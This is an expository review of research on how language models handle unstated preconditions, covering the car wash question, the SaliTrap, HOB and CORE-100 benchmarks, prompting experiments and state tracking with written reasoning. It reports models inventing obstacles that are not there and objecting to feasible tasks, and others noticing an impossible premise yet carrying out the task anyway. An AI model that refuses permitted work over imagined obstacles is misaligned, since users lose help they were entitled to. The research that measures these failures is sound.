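People routinely choose which preconditions to consider. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, point out that most drivers make sure they have the key before starting a car but don't check whether something is blocking the tailpipe. The engine needs a clear tailpipe too, but a blockage is rarely worth thinking about unless, for example, the neighbour's children have been playing behind the car with a bag of potatoes.

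Minimising the number of abnormal events doesn't always give the right answer. Vo and Foo note that McCarthy's method has almost the same flaw here as in the Yale shooting problem. Suppose a child pushes a potato into the tailpipe, and the driver then turns the key. Each action normally succeeds. We expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. But minimisation also allows an outcome where the potato fails to go in and the engine starts, because each outcome has one failed action.

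Sometimes an obstacle blocks only part of an action's effect. In another of their examples, a bulletproof jacket keeps the victim of a shooting alive, but the gun still makes a loud noise. If we made "the victim wears no jacket" a precondition of shooting, we would wrongly conclude that the gun makes no noise. So a precondition can be a condition for an action's normal effect as well as for carrying it out.

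The default also helps people understand each other, because speakers can mention the exceptions and leave the normal case unsaid. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy imagines hiring someone to build a bird cage. A builder who leaves off the top can't use the excuse that the customer never said the bird could fly, but a customer who wants the cage for a penguin should say so.

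### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question that relies on this convention spread across the internet. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to Kevin, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

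| | After walking | After driving |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the owner? | at the car wash | at the car wash |
| Where is the car? | at home | at the car wash |
| Is washing the car there possible? | no | yes |

A planning domain would include "the car is at the car wash" as a precondition of washing it there, so a planning program would choose to drive. Kevin mentions neither this precondition nor the car's location. A reader can infer that the car is not already at the car wash, because its owner would have said so if it were, just as the builder infers that the bird can fly.

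Jo calls the car wash question a clean modern example of the frame problem, in the broader philosophical sense, because the reader has to work out which unstated facts matter. The original frame problem covers only one step, inferring that the car stays at home when its owner walks. Overlooking that the car has to be at the car wash is closer to the qualification problem. It is an unusually easy case, though, because the missing condition is a basic part of washing a car rather than a remote possibility like a sea monster.

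Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test by Opper, a company that provides access to models from many developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Asked once, 42 of the 53 models chose to walk, usually giving the reasons that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, 33 were never right, and the other 15 gave mixed answers.

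Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive in the single run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. In the next ten runs, it gave the same reason but chose to walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose to walk.

Opper also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, or thought the question was whether 50 metres is worth driving. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that every human gets the answer right. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose to walk and 12 to drive.

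One famous question can't show how widespread the problem is. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes five questions of this kind, which is still very few. One is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repairs. Eight models averaged 40% on these five, and GPT-4o got none right.

### Impossible tasks with distracting numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test called SaliTrap, with 1,145 tasks that are impossible for a reason the prompt doesn't point out. Each task includes numbers, six on average, that could lead a model to attempt a calculation.

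| Kind of trap | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | carrying water in a slotted spoon |
| Unsuitable environment | 164 | filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station |
| Violation of time or biology | 301 | buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain |
| Violation of a rule | 485 | paying with a photograph of banknotes |

In one task, a shopper is buying goods worth 280 yuan at a supermarket that takes 30 yuan off larger purchases. The shopper plans to pay with 28 amusement park tokens, each with a face value of 10 yuan, and asks how much to pay and how much change to expect. A supermarket doesn't accept amusement park tokens, so the shopper can't pay this way, even though it's easy to calculate a price of 250 yuan after the discount and 30 yuan in change.

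The study tested 12 models without special instructions, and a language model graded the answers. A model avoided the trap if it identified the problem and declined to do the task.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Avoided it, missing prerequisites only | Never objected | Noticed but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 30.3% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 52.8% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
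| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 41.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 36.9% | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 25.1% | 49.4% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 24.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 13.8% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 19.5% | 59.7% | 16.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 18.0% | 9.7% | 60.0% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 9.2% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 6.2% | 59.7% | 27.8% |
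| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 6.2% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

The traps with a missing prerequisite are the closest to the qualification problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall but avoided only 30.3% of them, while GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8%. The overall ranking depends heavily on the rule violations, which make up 42% of the tasks. Some of the other tasks have little to do with preconditions. For example, in one task a person plans to study to raise their score on an exam that is already over.

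Wu and colleagues selected the tasks for their difficulty, so these rates don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. A strong model attempted each draft. If it noticed the hidden problem, another model rewrote the task to make the problem harder to notice. Only drafts that had caused a failure could enter the test. Four of the 12 tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, took turns attempting the drafts, so the selection may have lowered their scores more than the other models' scores. The test also keeps up to five versions of the same basic idea, so its 1,145 tasks cover fewer than 1,145 independent situations.

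### More numbers and lower scores

When a task contained more numbers, models avoided fewer traps and more often started calculating before they noticed the problem. Both patterns appeared in all four kinds of trap, and avoidance fell most steeply for missing prerequisites.

Wu and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that would produce this result. Suppose a model notices a trap with probability σ(μ − Λ), where μ is the strength of the evidence for the trap, Λ is the total pull of the numbers, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Each number with a pull of λ then multiplies the odds of noticing by e^−λ. If λ is 0.2, six such numbers lower a 50% chance of noticing to about 23%. The formula can't confirm this decline because it assumes that extra numbers never help.

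The comparison is also between different tasks, and those with more numbers may be longer or have better-hidden traps. Missing-prerequisite tasks, which were hard for most models, contain the most numbers on average. Adding numbers to the same task one at a time would be a more convincing test. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind. Hiding or contradicting the distance in the car wash question moved all seven models tested towards driving.

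### Models that noticed the problem and carried on

GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 often recognised that a task was impossible and did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues report that the models did this in 86.2% and 81.8%, respectively, of the cases in which they had noticed the problem, but these percentages exclude answers in which a model noticed it and refused straight away. With those answers included, both models did the calculation in roughly 60% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in less than 20%.

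A model that notices an unmet precondition but complies anyway usually does less harm than one that misses it. If the model says that the supermarket won't accept a shopper's tokens and then calculates the change, the shopper is still warned. When an agent carries out its own plan, the warning helps only if the agent stops or someone reads it in time.

The researchers then retested four of the models on these cases. When they replaced the task with a plain statement of the obstacle and asked the models to judge it, each model answered correctly 90% to 97% of the time. They also tried keeping the task and adding a warning that its premise might be impossible. GLM-5.1 then answered correctly in 98.8% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 60.1%. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 that the task was a trap raised its rate to 95.5%.

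They also tested three general instructions on all 1,145 tasks, using GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Instruction before the task | GLM-5.1: avoided | GLM-5.1: never objected | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: avoided | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: never objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check that the tools, materials and conditions allow the task | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a one-sentence verdict, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
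| Watch for a hidden premise that is impossible | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

All three instructions helped a lot, but much more with noticing the problem than with acting on it. When GLM-5.1 had to give a verdict first, it almost always objected but avoided fewer than half of the traps. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format led to perfunctory verdicts that had little influence on the rest of the answer.

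Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Without any instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised no objection in 43.0% of tasks here, but in 51.8% of the same tasks in the main test. SaliTrap also contains no feasible tasks, which is a more serious limitation. A model that rejected every request with a plausible reason could do very well, so any gains from the instructions may partly come from a greater tendency to object.

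### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

The program that tried to move a glued block might have no rule about glue, or it might have the rule but not treat it as relevant. These failures need different remedies, because adding the rule helps only in the first case.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models they tested had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Their follow-up questions support this for only some of the failures. The researchers repeated only the tasks in which a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, so it had already shown that it knew about the obstacle. For DeepSeek-R1, this covers 16% of the tasks and leaves out the 60% in which it never objected, where missing knowledge is most likely to be the cause.

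The car wash question gives better evidence of unused knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 presumably knows that a car wash needs a car. After it recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The question was leading, but the model probably couldn't have used the hint without that knowledge. Tang also attributes the errors on the five similar questions to unused knowledge, but did not test separately whether the models had it.

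Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether two open models internally represent hidden constraints. They used pairs of prompts, one with a hidden constraint and one without. A simple classifier could identify from a model's internal state which prompt it had received, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts also differ in wording, so the classifier may have detected the wording instead of the constraint.

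Li and colleagues then copied part of the model's internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint into its processing of a prompt that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this typically multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. They conclude that the models' difficulty lies in passing the information on to the decision. Another possible explanation for the GPT-OSS-20B result is that the information the classifier found plays no part in how that model chooses an answer.

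Models can also find missing conditions when asked to look for them. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a planning program that couldn't solve a task because the microwave was never on. A language model identified that the domain had no action for switching it on and supplied one.

When a condition rarely appears in writing, it is harder to tell whether a model never learned it or knows it but doesn't connect it with the task. In *SIMMER* (2026), a test of cooking plans, models often left out steps that recipes take for granted, such as washing dirty eggs before cracking them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask about the condition on its own after each failure and mix in similar questions with the opposite answer. For example, in the funnel task in SaliTrap, someone plans to carry sand in an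 open funnel. A model that failed this task would be asked whether an open funnel can hold sand and whether a bucket can. If it got both right, missing knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for its mistake.

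## Telling real obstacles from imagined ones

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may recommend driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Both kinds of model give the right answer when the goal is to wash the car. To tell them apart, we can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car can now stay at home, so the first model switches to walking, while the second still recommends driving.

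SaliTrap can't separate such models either, because it has no feasible tasks. Unnecessary caution is also a mistake, as when models invented preconditions in planning tests. *The Model Says Walk* therefore measures both missed and imagined obstacles by checking whether a model's choice changes when the obstacle is removed.

### Scoring questions in pairs

Each scenario in the study offers two actions. One is the cautious action that a hidden constraint requires, such as driving. The other is the tempting action that an obvious cue suggests, such as walking a short distance. Let p_A be the proportion of answers that choose the cautious action when the constraint applies, and p_R the proportion that choose it after an edit has removed the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference:

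S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity (S) is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that ignores the constraint. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two versions, is (1 + S)/2.

In the study's most careful experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. It would have scored 100% if only the questions with a constraint were counted. A model that always chose caution would also score 100% on those questions, but its p_R would be 1.00, so its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy would be at the chance level of 0.5.

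Ordinary accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates:

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is the rate of imagined obstacles and 1 − p_A is the rate of missed real ones. Any model with a higher rate of imagined obstacles than missed ones therefore scores too high on a test without paired questions.

### How distance competes with the constraint

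The study begins with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the researchers could read the exact probabilities that each model assigns to "walk" and "drive" as its answer. Their score is log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model gives "walk" the higher probability. For example, a score of +2.4 means "walk" is about 11 times as likely as "drive".

The experiment varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, it used the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car wash curve would be flat and below zero at every distance. If the model treated it as one consideration among others, the curve would fall with distance, much like the coffee shop curve, but lie lower.

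All seven models showed the second pattern.

| Model | Score at 10 m: car wash | Score at 10 m: coffee | First distance at which it prefers driving: car wash | First distance: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
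| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Qwen3-32B preferred walking to a car wash one kilometre away and switched to driving only at two kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, but it was barely inclined to walk even for coffee 10 metres away, so the need to have the car at the car wash only had to shift its preference slightly to produce the right answer. Its preference for driving to the car wash also grew with distance, which wouldn't have happened if the need for the car had alone determined its answer.

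The two curves correlated at 0.80 or higher for every model, and the researchers describe the constraint as a roughly constant shift. Correlation is weak evidence for this because it ignores steepness, so a nearly flat curve of the same shape would correlate just as well. The shift also wasn't very constant for Qwen3-8B, where it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9. The six car wash curves that cross from walking to driving are more convincing evidence, since no curve would cross if the constraint acted as a strict requirement. The method makes a model answer immediately, so the curves don't show what it would choose after writing out its reasoning.

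A constraint can act as a shift and still lead a model to the correct answer every time. In the test that varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, the curves again had similar shapes, but the shift was so large that four of six models chose correctly at every distance.

### Objects that have to come along

To find out how common such failures are, the researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and tested 14 models on it. The constraints in the prompts fall into five groups.

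| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | the shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | a petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | a person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | a car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence questions were the hardest group for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B had preferred driving to the car wash at every distance but got only 31.7% of the presence questions right, so its success on the car wash problem didn't reflect a general grasp of presence constraints.

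One possible reason is that people have to mention a flat tyre for it to matter, whereas they rarely mention where their car is. The cues may also contribute, because HOB combines presence constraints only with cues about distance and efficiency, and distance cues were the hardest kind. In 19 scenarios with three levels of cue strength, average accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one.

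HOB also includes versions of its questions rewritten to remove the constraint. Average accuracy was 74% on these and 84% on the originals. This suggests that the models are too cautious but doesn't establish it. The rewrites changed more than the constraint, differing in length from the originals by ten words on average, and the language model that graded the answers had been told about the constraint.

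### A hundred closely matched pairs

CORE-100, the study's third experiment, uses pairs of scenarios that differ by as little as one word. In one pair, the first scenario has a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the second has a lamp that is light enough. The goal, the question and the two possible actions stay the same.

Twenty-two trained people who had not written the paper checked the scenarios. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario within a round. A pair stayed only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action in each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 were included in the test.

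The rejected scenarios show how uncertain everyday obstacles can be. One relied on jewellery shops not replacing watch batteries, but many do. Another has the same label as HOB's car wash question, so the most famous example may have failed the check. That would not be very surprising, since more than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll chose to walk.

Ten models then chose between the two actions, seven times for each version.

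| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
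| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Every model reported nonexistent obstacles more often than it missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well all ten did. Ordinary accuracy also ranks the models differently than selectivity does. Claude Opus 4.6 is first by p_A but fourth by selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 moves up from fifth to second.

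Imagined obstacles were about equally common in all five groups of constraints, but missed obstacles were concentrated in the presence group, where the models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% in each of the other groups. The researchers conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. This is true of GPT-5.4, which got 47% of the presence questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. There were only 16 presence scenarios, so these two models may still fail occasionally.

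Selectivity gives equal weight to missing a real obstacle and imagining one, although the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Someone who drives to buy a gift card because of an imagined obstacle still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash because of a missed one can't wash the car. DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6% of real obstacles and imagined one in 12.1% of the questions that had none, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 missed none and imagined one in 18.4%. With obstacles in half of all questions, Claude Opus 4.6 would be the better choice if missing an obstacle were more than 1.75 times as harmful as imagining one.

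Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, who scored 0.87. New raters would probably score lower, because the original raters' own answers determined which scenarios stayed in the test. At least four of the five had to agree on each version, so their p_A could not fall below 0.8 and their p_R could not rise above 0.2, which guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.6. The gap between the raters and the next three models is also within the margin of error.

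### A prompt that stopped working

Telling a model how to structure its reasoning can help it miss fewer obstacles. Jo did this for the car wash question with STAR, a job interview format that stands for situation, task, action and result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to drive, the correct answer, in none of 20 attempts without STAR and in 17 of 20 with it. Telling the model where the car was parked, without STAR, led to only six correct answers.

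The task step seems to have made the difference. The model described the task mainly in terms of the car, for example as getting the car to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then gave the same ten-line prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose to drive in all 100 attempts. But STAR worked far less well as part of the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching program. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

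Jo attributes this to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, one response recommended walking, worked through the STAR steps, then recommended driving. But Jo's explanation doesn't fit most of the failures. If the model had reasoned correctly but too late, its responses should have mentioned that the car had to be there, and with the first profile, none of the 20 did. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which may have left too little room for the reasoning.

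Neither study included a question like the one about the gift card, so STAR may have made the models favour driving in general. The second study also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score was due to the prompt.

### Twelve attempts to improve selectivity

*The Model Says Walk* tested three instructions on four models, using both versions of the CORE-100 questions. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 comparisons, all specified in advance, only one showed an improvement after correction for the number of tests. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04.

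The instruction to list conditions raised GPT-5.4's p_A by only 0.004, while its p_R rose by 0.049. It should have helped this model in particular, because all the obstacles GPT-5.4 missed were presence constraints, which left plenty of room to improve. In an additional test, the researchers told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. This lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, almost entirely because it imagined more obstacles.

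The answer format may have weakened the instructions. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to answer before it can list any conditions, the order Jo warns against. DeepSeek R1, the model that improved, does reason beforehand. However, GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and breaking the goal into steps seemed to make it slightly less selective.

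The instruction to list conditions did help GPT-5.4 on HOB, which allowed free-form answers. The share of questions it answered correctly all ten times rose from 72% to 82% for questions with a constraint and from 59% to 71% for those without one. Greater caution can't explain this, since both scores improved. Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, but only because its score on questions without a constraint doubled. Its score on questions with one fell from 67% to 57%.

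Li and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion about prompting. They tested four similar instructions on ten models, with another language model as the judge. On average, each instruction widened the gap between accuracy with a constraint and accuracy without one by more than 40 percentage points, mostly because the models appeared to imagine far more obstacles.

A faulty judge could produce the same pattern. *The Model Says Walk* had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correct grades were already known. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When the prompt also described the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free questions as wrong. If Li and colleagues' judge had similar information, many of the obstacles their models seemed to imagine may have been grading errors.

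### First in one test and tenth in another

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest selectivity on CORE-100, but it avoided 14.4% of the traps in the SaliTrap test by Wu and colleagues and ranked tenth of 12 models. Four models appear in both tests, and their ranking on one is almost the reverse of their ranking on the other.

| Model | CORE-100: selectivity | CORE-100: p_R | SaliTrap: avoided the trap | SaliTrap: never objected |
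|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 14.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 23.8% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 41.2% | 37.1% |

The most obvious difference is that CORE-100 supplies the right action as one of two options, so the model only has to choose it. In SaliTrap, the model has to raise the objection itself and then decline the task. In a third of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the objection but didn't decline.

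Research on other subjects confirms that choosing an answer can be easier than producing one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, the ranking of several models changed.

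That shortcut wouldn't work on CORE-100. Both versions of a scenario have the same two options, so a model that relied only on the options would make the same choice each time and have a selectivity of zero. A change of format also doesn't always affect rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries (2026)* compared the two formats on 850 pairs of news questions. Scores were lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers, but the chatbots ranked in the same order.

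CORE-100 and SaliTrap may therefore conflict for other reasons as well, such as SaliTrap's distracting numbers and its selection of especially hard tasks, at least some of which were originally in Chinese. A tendency to imagine obstacles can also help a model on SaliTrap but never hurt it. The two models in the table with the higher p_R did avoid more traps than the other two, but four models are too few to establish a connection.

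A forced choice is like a user asking which of two plans is better, while an open request is like a user asking for help with a plan they have already chosen. To find out how much the format matters, researchers could turn the CORE-100 pairs into open requests. One user might ask how long it will take to carry a couch home, and another might ask the same about a lamp. A selective model would object to carrying the couch and just answer the question about the lamp.

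## Why writing out steps helps a model track the state

Answering without reasoning first, as some models had to on CORE-100, is probably an even greater handicap in projection. Each action starts from the state the previous one left, so a person with pencil and paper would work out one state, write it down and then work out the next. A language model that answers immediately has nowhere to write the intermediate states.

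### A fixed number of layers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for that token and for earlier ones. The number of layers is the same whether the prompt describes two actions or two thousand, so a longer prompt lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps that each depend on the result of the previous one.

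Writing out steps lets a model do more computations in sequence. Each token it writes becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, so a result that took all the layers to reach is then available at the bottom layer for the next computation.

Some projections don't need a long chain. A basic PDDL action makes a fluent true or false regardless of its previous value. If a plan is executable, the final value of "truck 2 is at depot 1" depends only on the last action that added or deleted this fluent, or on the starting state if no action did. A model can find this value without working out the states in between. This fits the finding by Tang, Zhao and colleagues that models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question is clear.

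The lookup fails when an action's effect depends on the current state. For example, the result of "Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 3" depends on what was in each box before the swap.

### Five people in five rooms

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli start in rooms 1 to 5 and then swap rooms four times.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
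| Ana and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Cleo swap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cleo swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo and Eli swap | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Each row follows easily from the row above. Without the table, finding Eli's room means tracing it back through the swaps. Eli got it from Cleo, who got it from Ben, who got it from Ana, who started in room 1.

A faster way is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps then take ten rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

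When fewer items are being rearranged, there are better shortcuts for tracking them. If two people keep swapping rooms, they are back where they started after any even number of swaps, so a model only needs to know whether the number is odd or even. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that transformers with a fixed number of layers can handle all problems of a type mathematicians call solvable. This type includes permutations (rearrangements) of up to four items, but not of five.

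Researchers therefore often use five items as their test case. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a fixed number of layers of simple parallel operations can solve. NC¹, which contains TC⁰, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ can be turned into tracking a permutation of five objects. If the two classes differ, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, a transformer that answers immediately can't track five objects through sequences of every length.

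Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that written steps remove this limit. A circuit is made of gates, each of which performs one simple operation on one or two inputs. In their proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate at a time and looks back for the inputs of the next, so with T written steps it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Tracking five objects requires the number of steps to grow only in proportion to the number of permutations. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the limit remains.

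They also trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. In one version, training included the intermediate permutations as extra correct answers, but the model couldn't read them back as input. It still did poorly, while models that wrote the permutations out did well even with few layers, so the extra information in the training data doesn't explain the difference.

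Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one token to the next, don't need to write out steps. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), a recurrent network learned a similar task with a single layer at every sequence length tested, while the transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew.

### Failures after two events

Models also fail on very short sequences, which the theorem can't explain. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B two permutations of five items and asked for the resulting state. Without visible reasoning, the model was right in 3 of 100 cases. It typically gave the second permutation alone as the answer. Combining two permutations takes only one step, so it is more likely that the model hadn't learned to do this without writing out its reasoning than that it had too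 few layers.

The same model was right in 96 of 100 cases when it could write out its reasoning. It made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 events, where it wrote about 240 tokens per event. It got the whole series of states right in six of eight cases with 128 events, and in one of four cases with 256 events.

Lee also gave ten models documents with 1,000 room swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five documents by reasoning, while five of the other models solved at most one. Five documents are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that the best current models can keep track of a written state through a very long series of changes. This takes a lot of text, typically almost 28,000 tokens of reasoning per document for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens every time without giving an answer.

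### Files with changing locks

An agent's written reasoning has to lead to the right action as well as the right state. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this in a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in one of two folders and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, leave locked files alone and make sure the report is locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

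The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file it was, but not whether it is now locked. If beta.log was locked at the start, one toggle unlocks it and a second locks it again. The full history of messages and commands stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state. It can also use a turn to check a file.

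This is much easier than tracking five people, because all that matters is whether the number of toggles is odd or even, and each episode has just three. The theorem about permutations is therefore barely relevant to the results.

Reasoning could help the agent by giving it extra computation just before it acts and, if the reasoning stays in the prompt, by serving as notes for later turns. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi switched reasoning on or off and removed different parts of the agent's earlier replies from the prompt. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder that targeted a locked file.

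| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Generating reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining the reasoning as well lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agent's success rate on the whole task rose from 44% to 76% when it reasoned and kept only its commands, so it didn't avoid violations by doing less.

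Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt helped more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, it reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped agents that had to act without new reasoning. In 400 saved situations, Qwen3.5-9B targeted a locked file 39 times when the prompt contained only its earlier commands, but five times when the prompt also included its earlier reasoning. Part of this improvement came from the agent moving fewer files of any kind. It made 24 safe moves of log files with the old reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without it.

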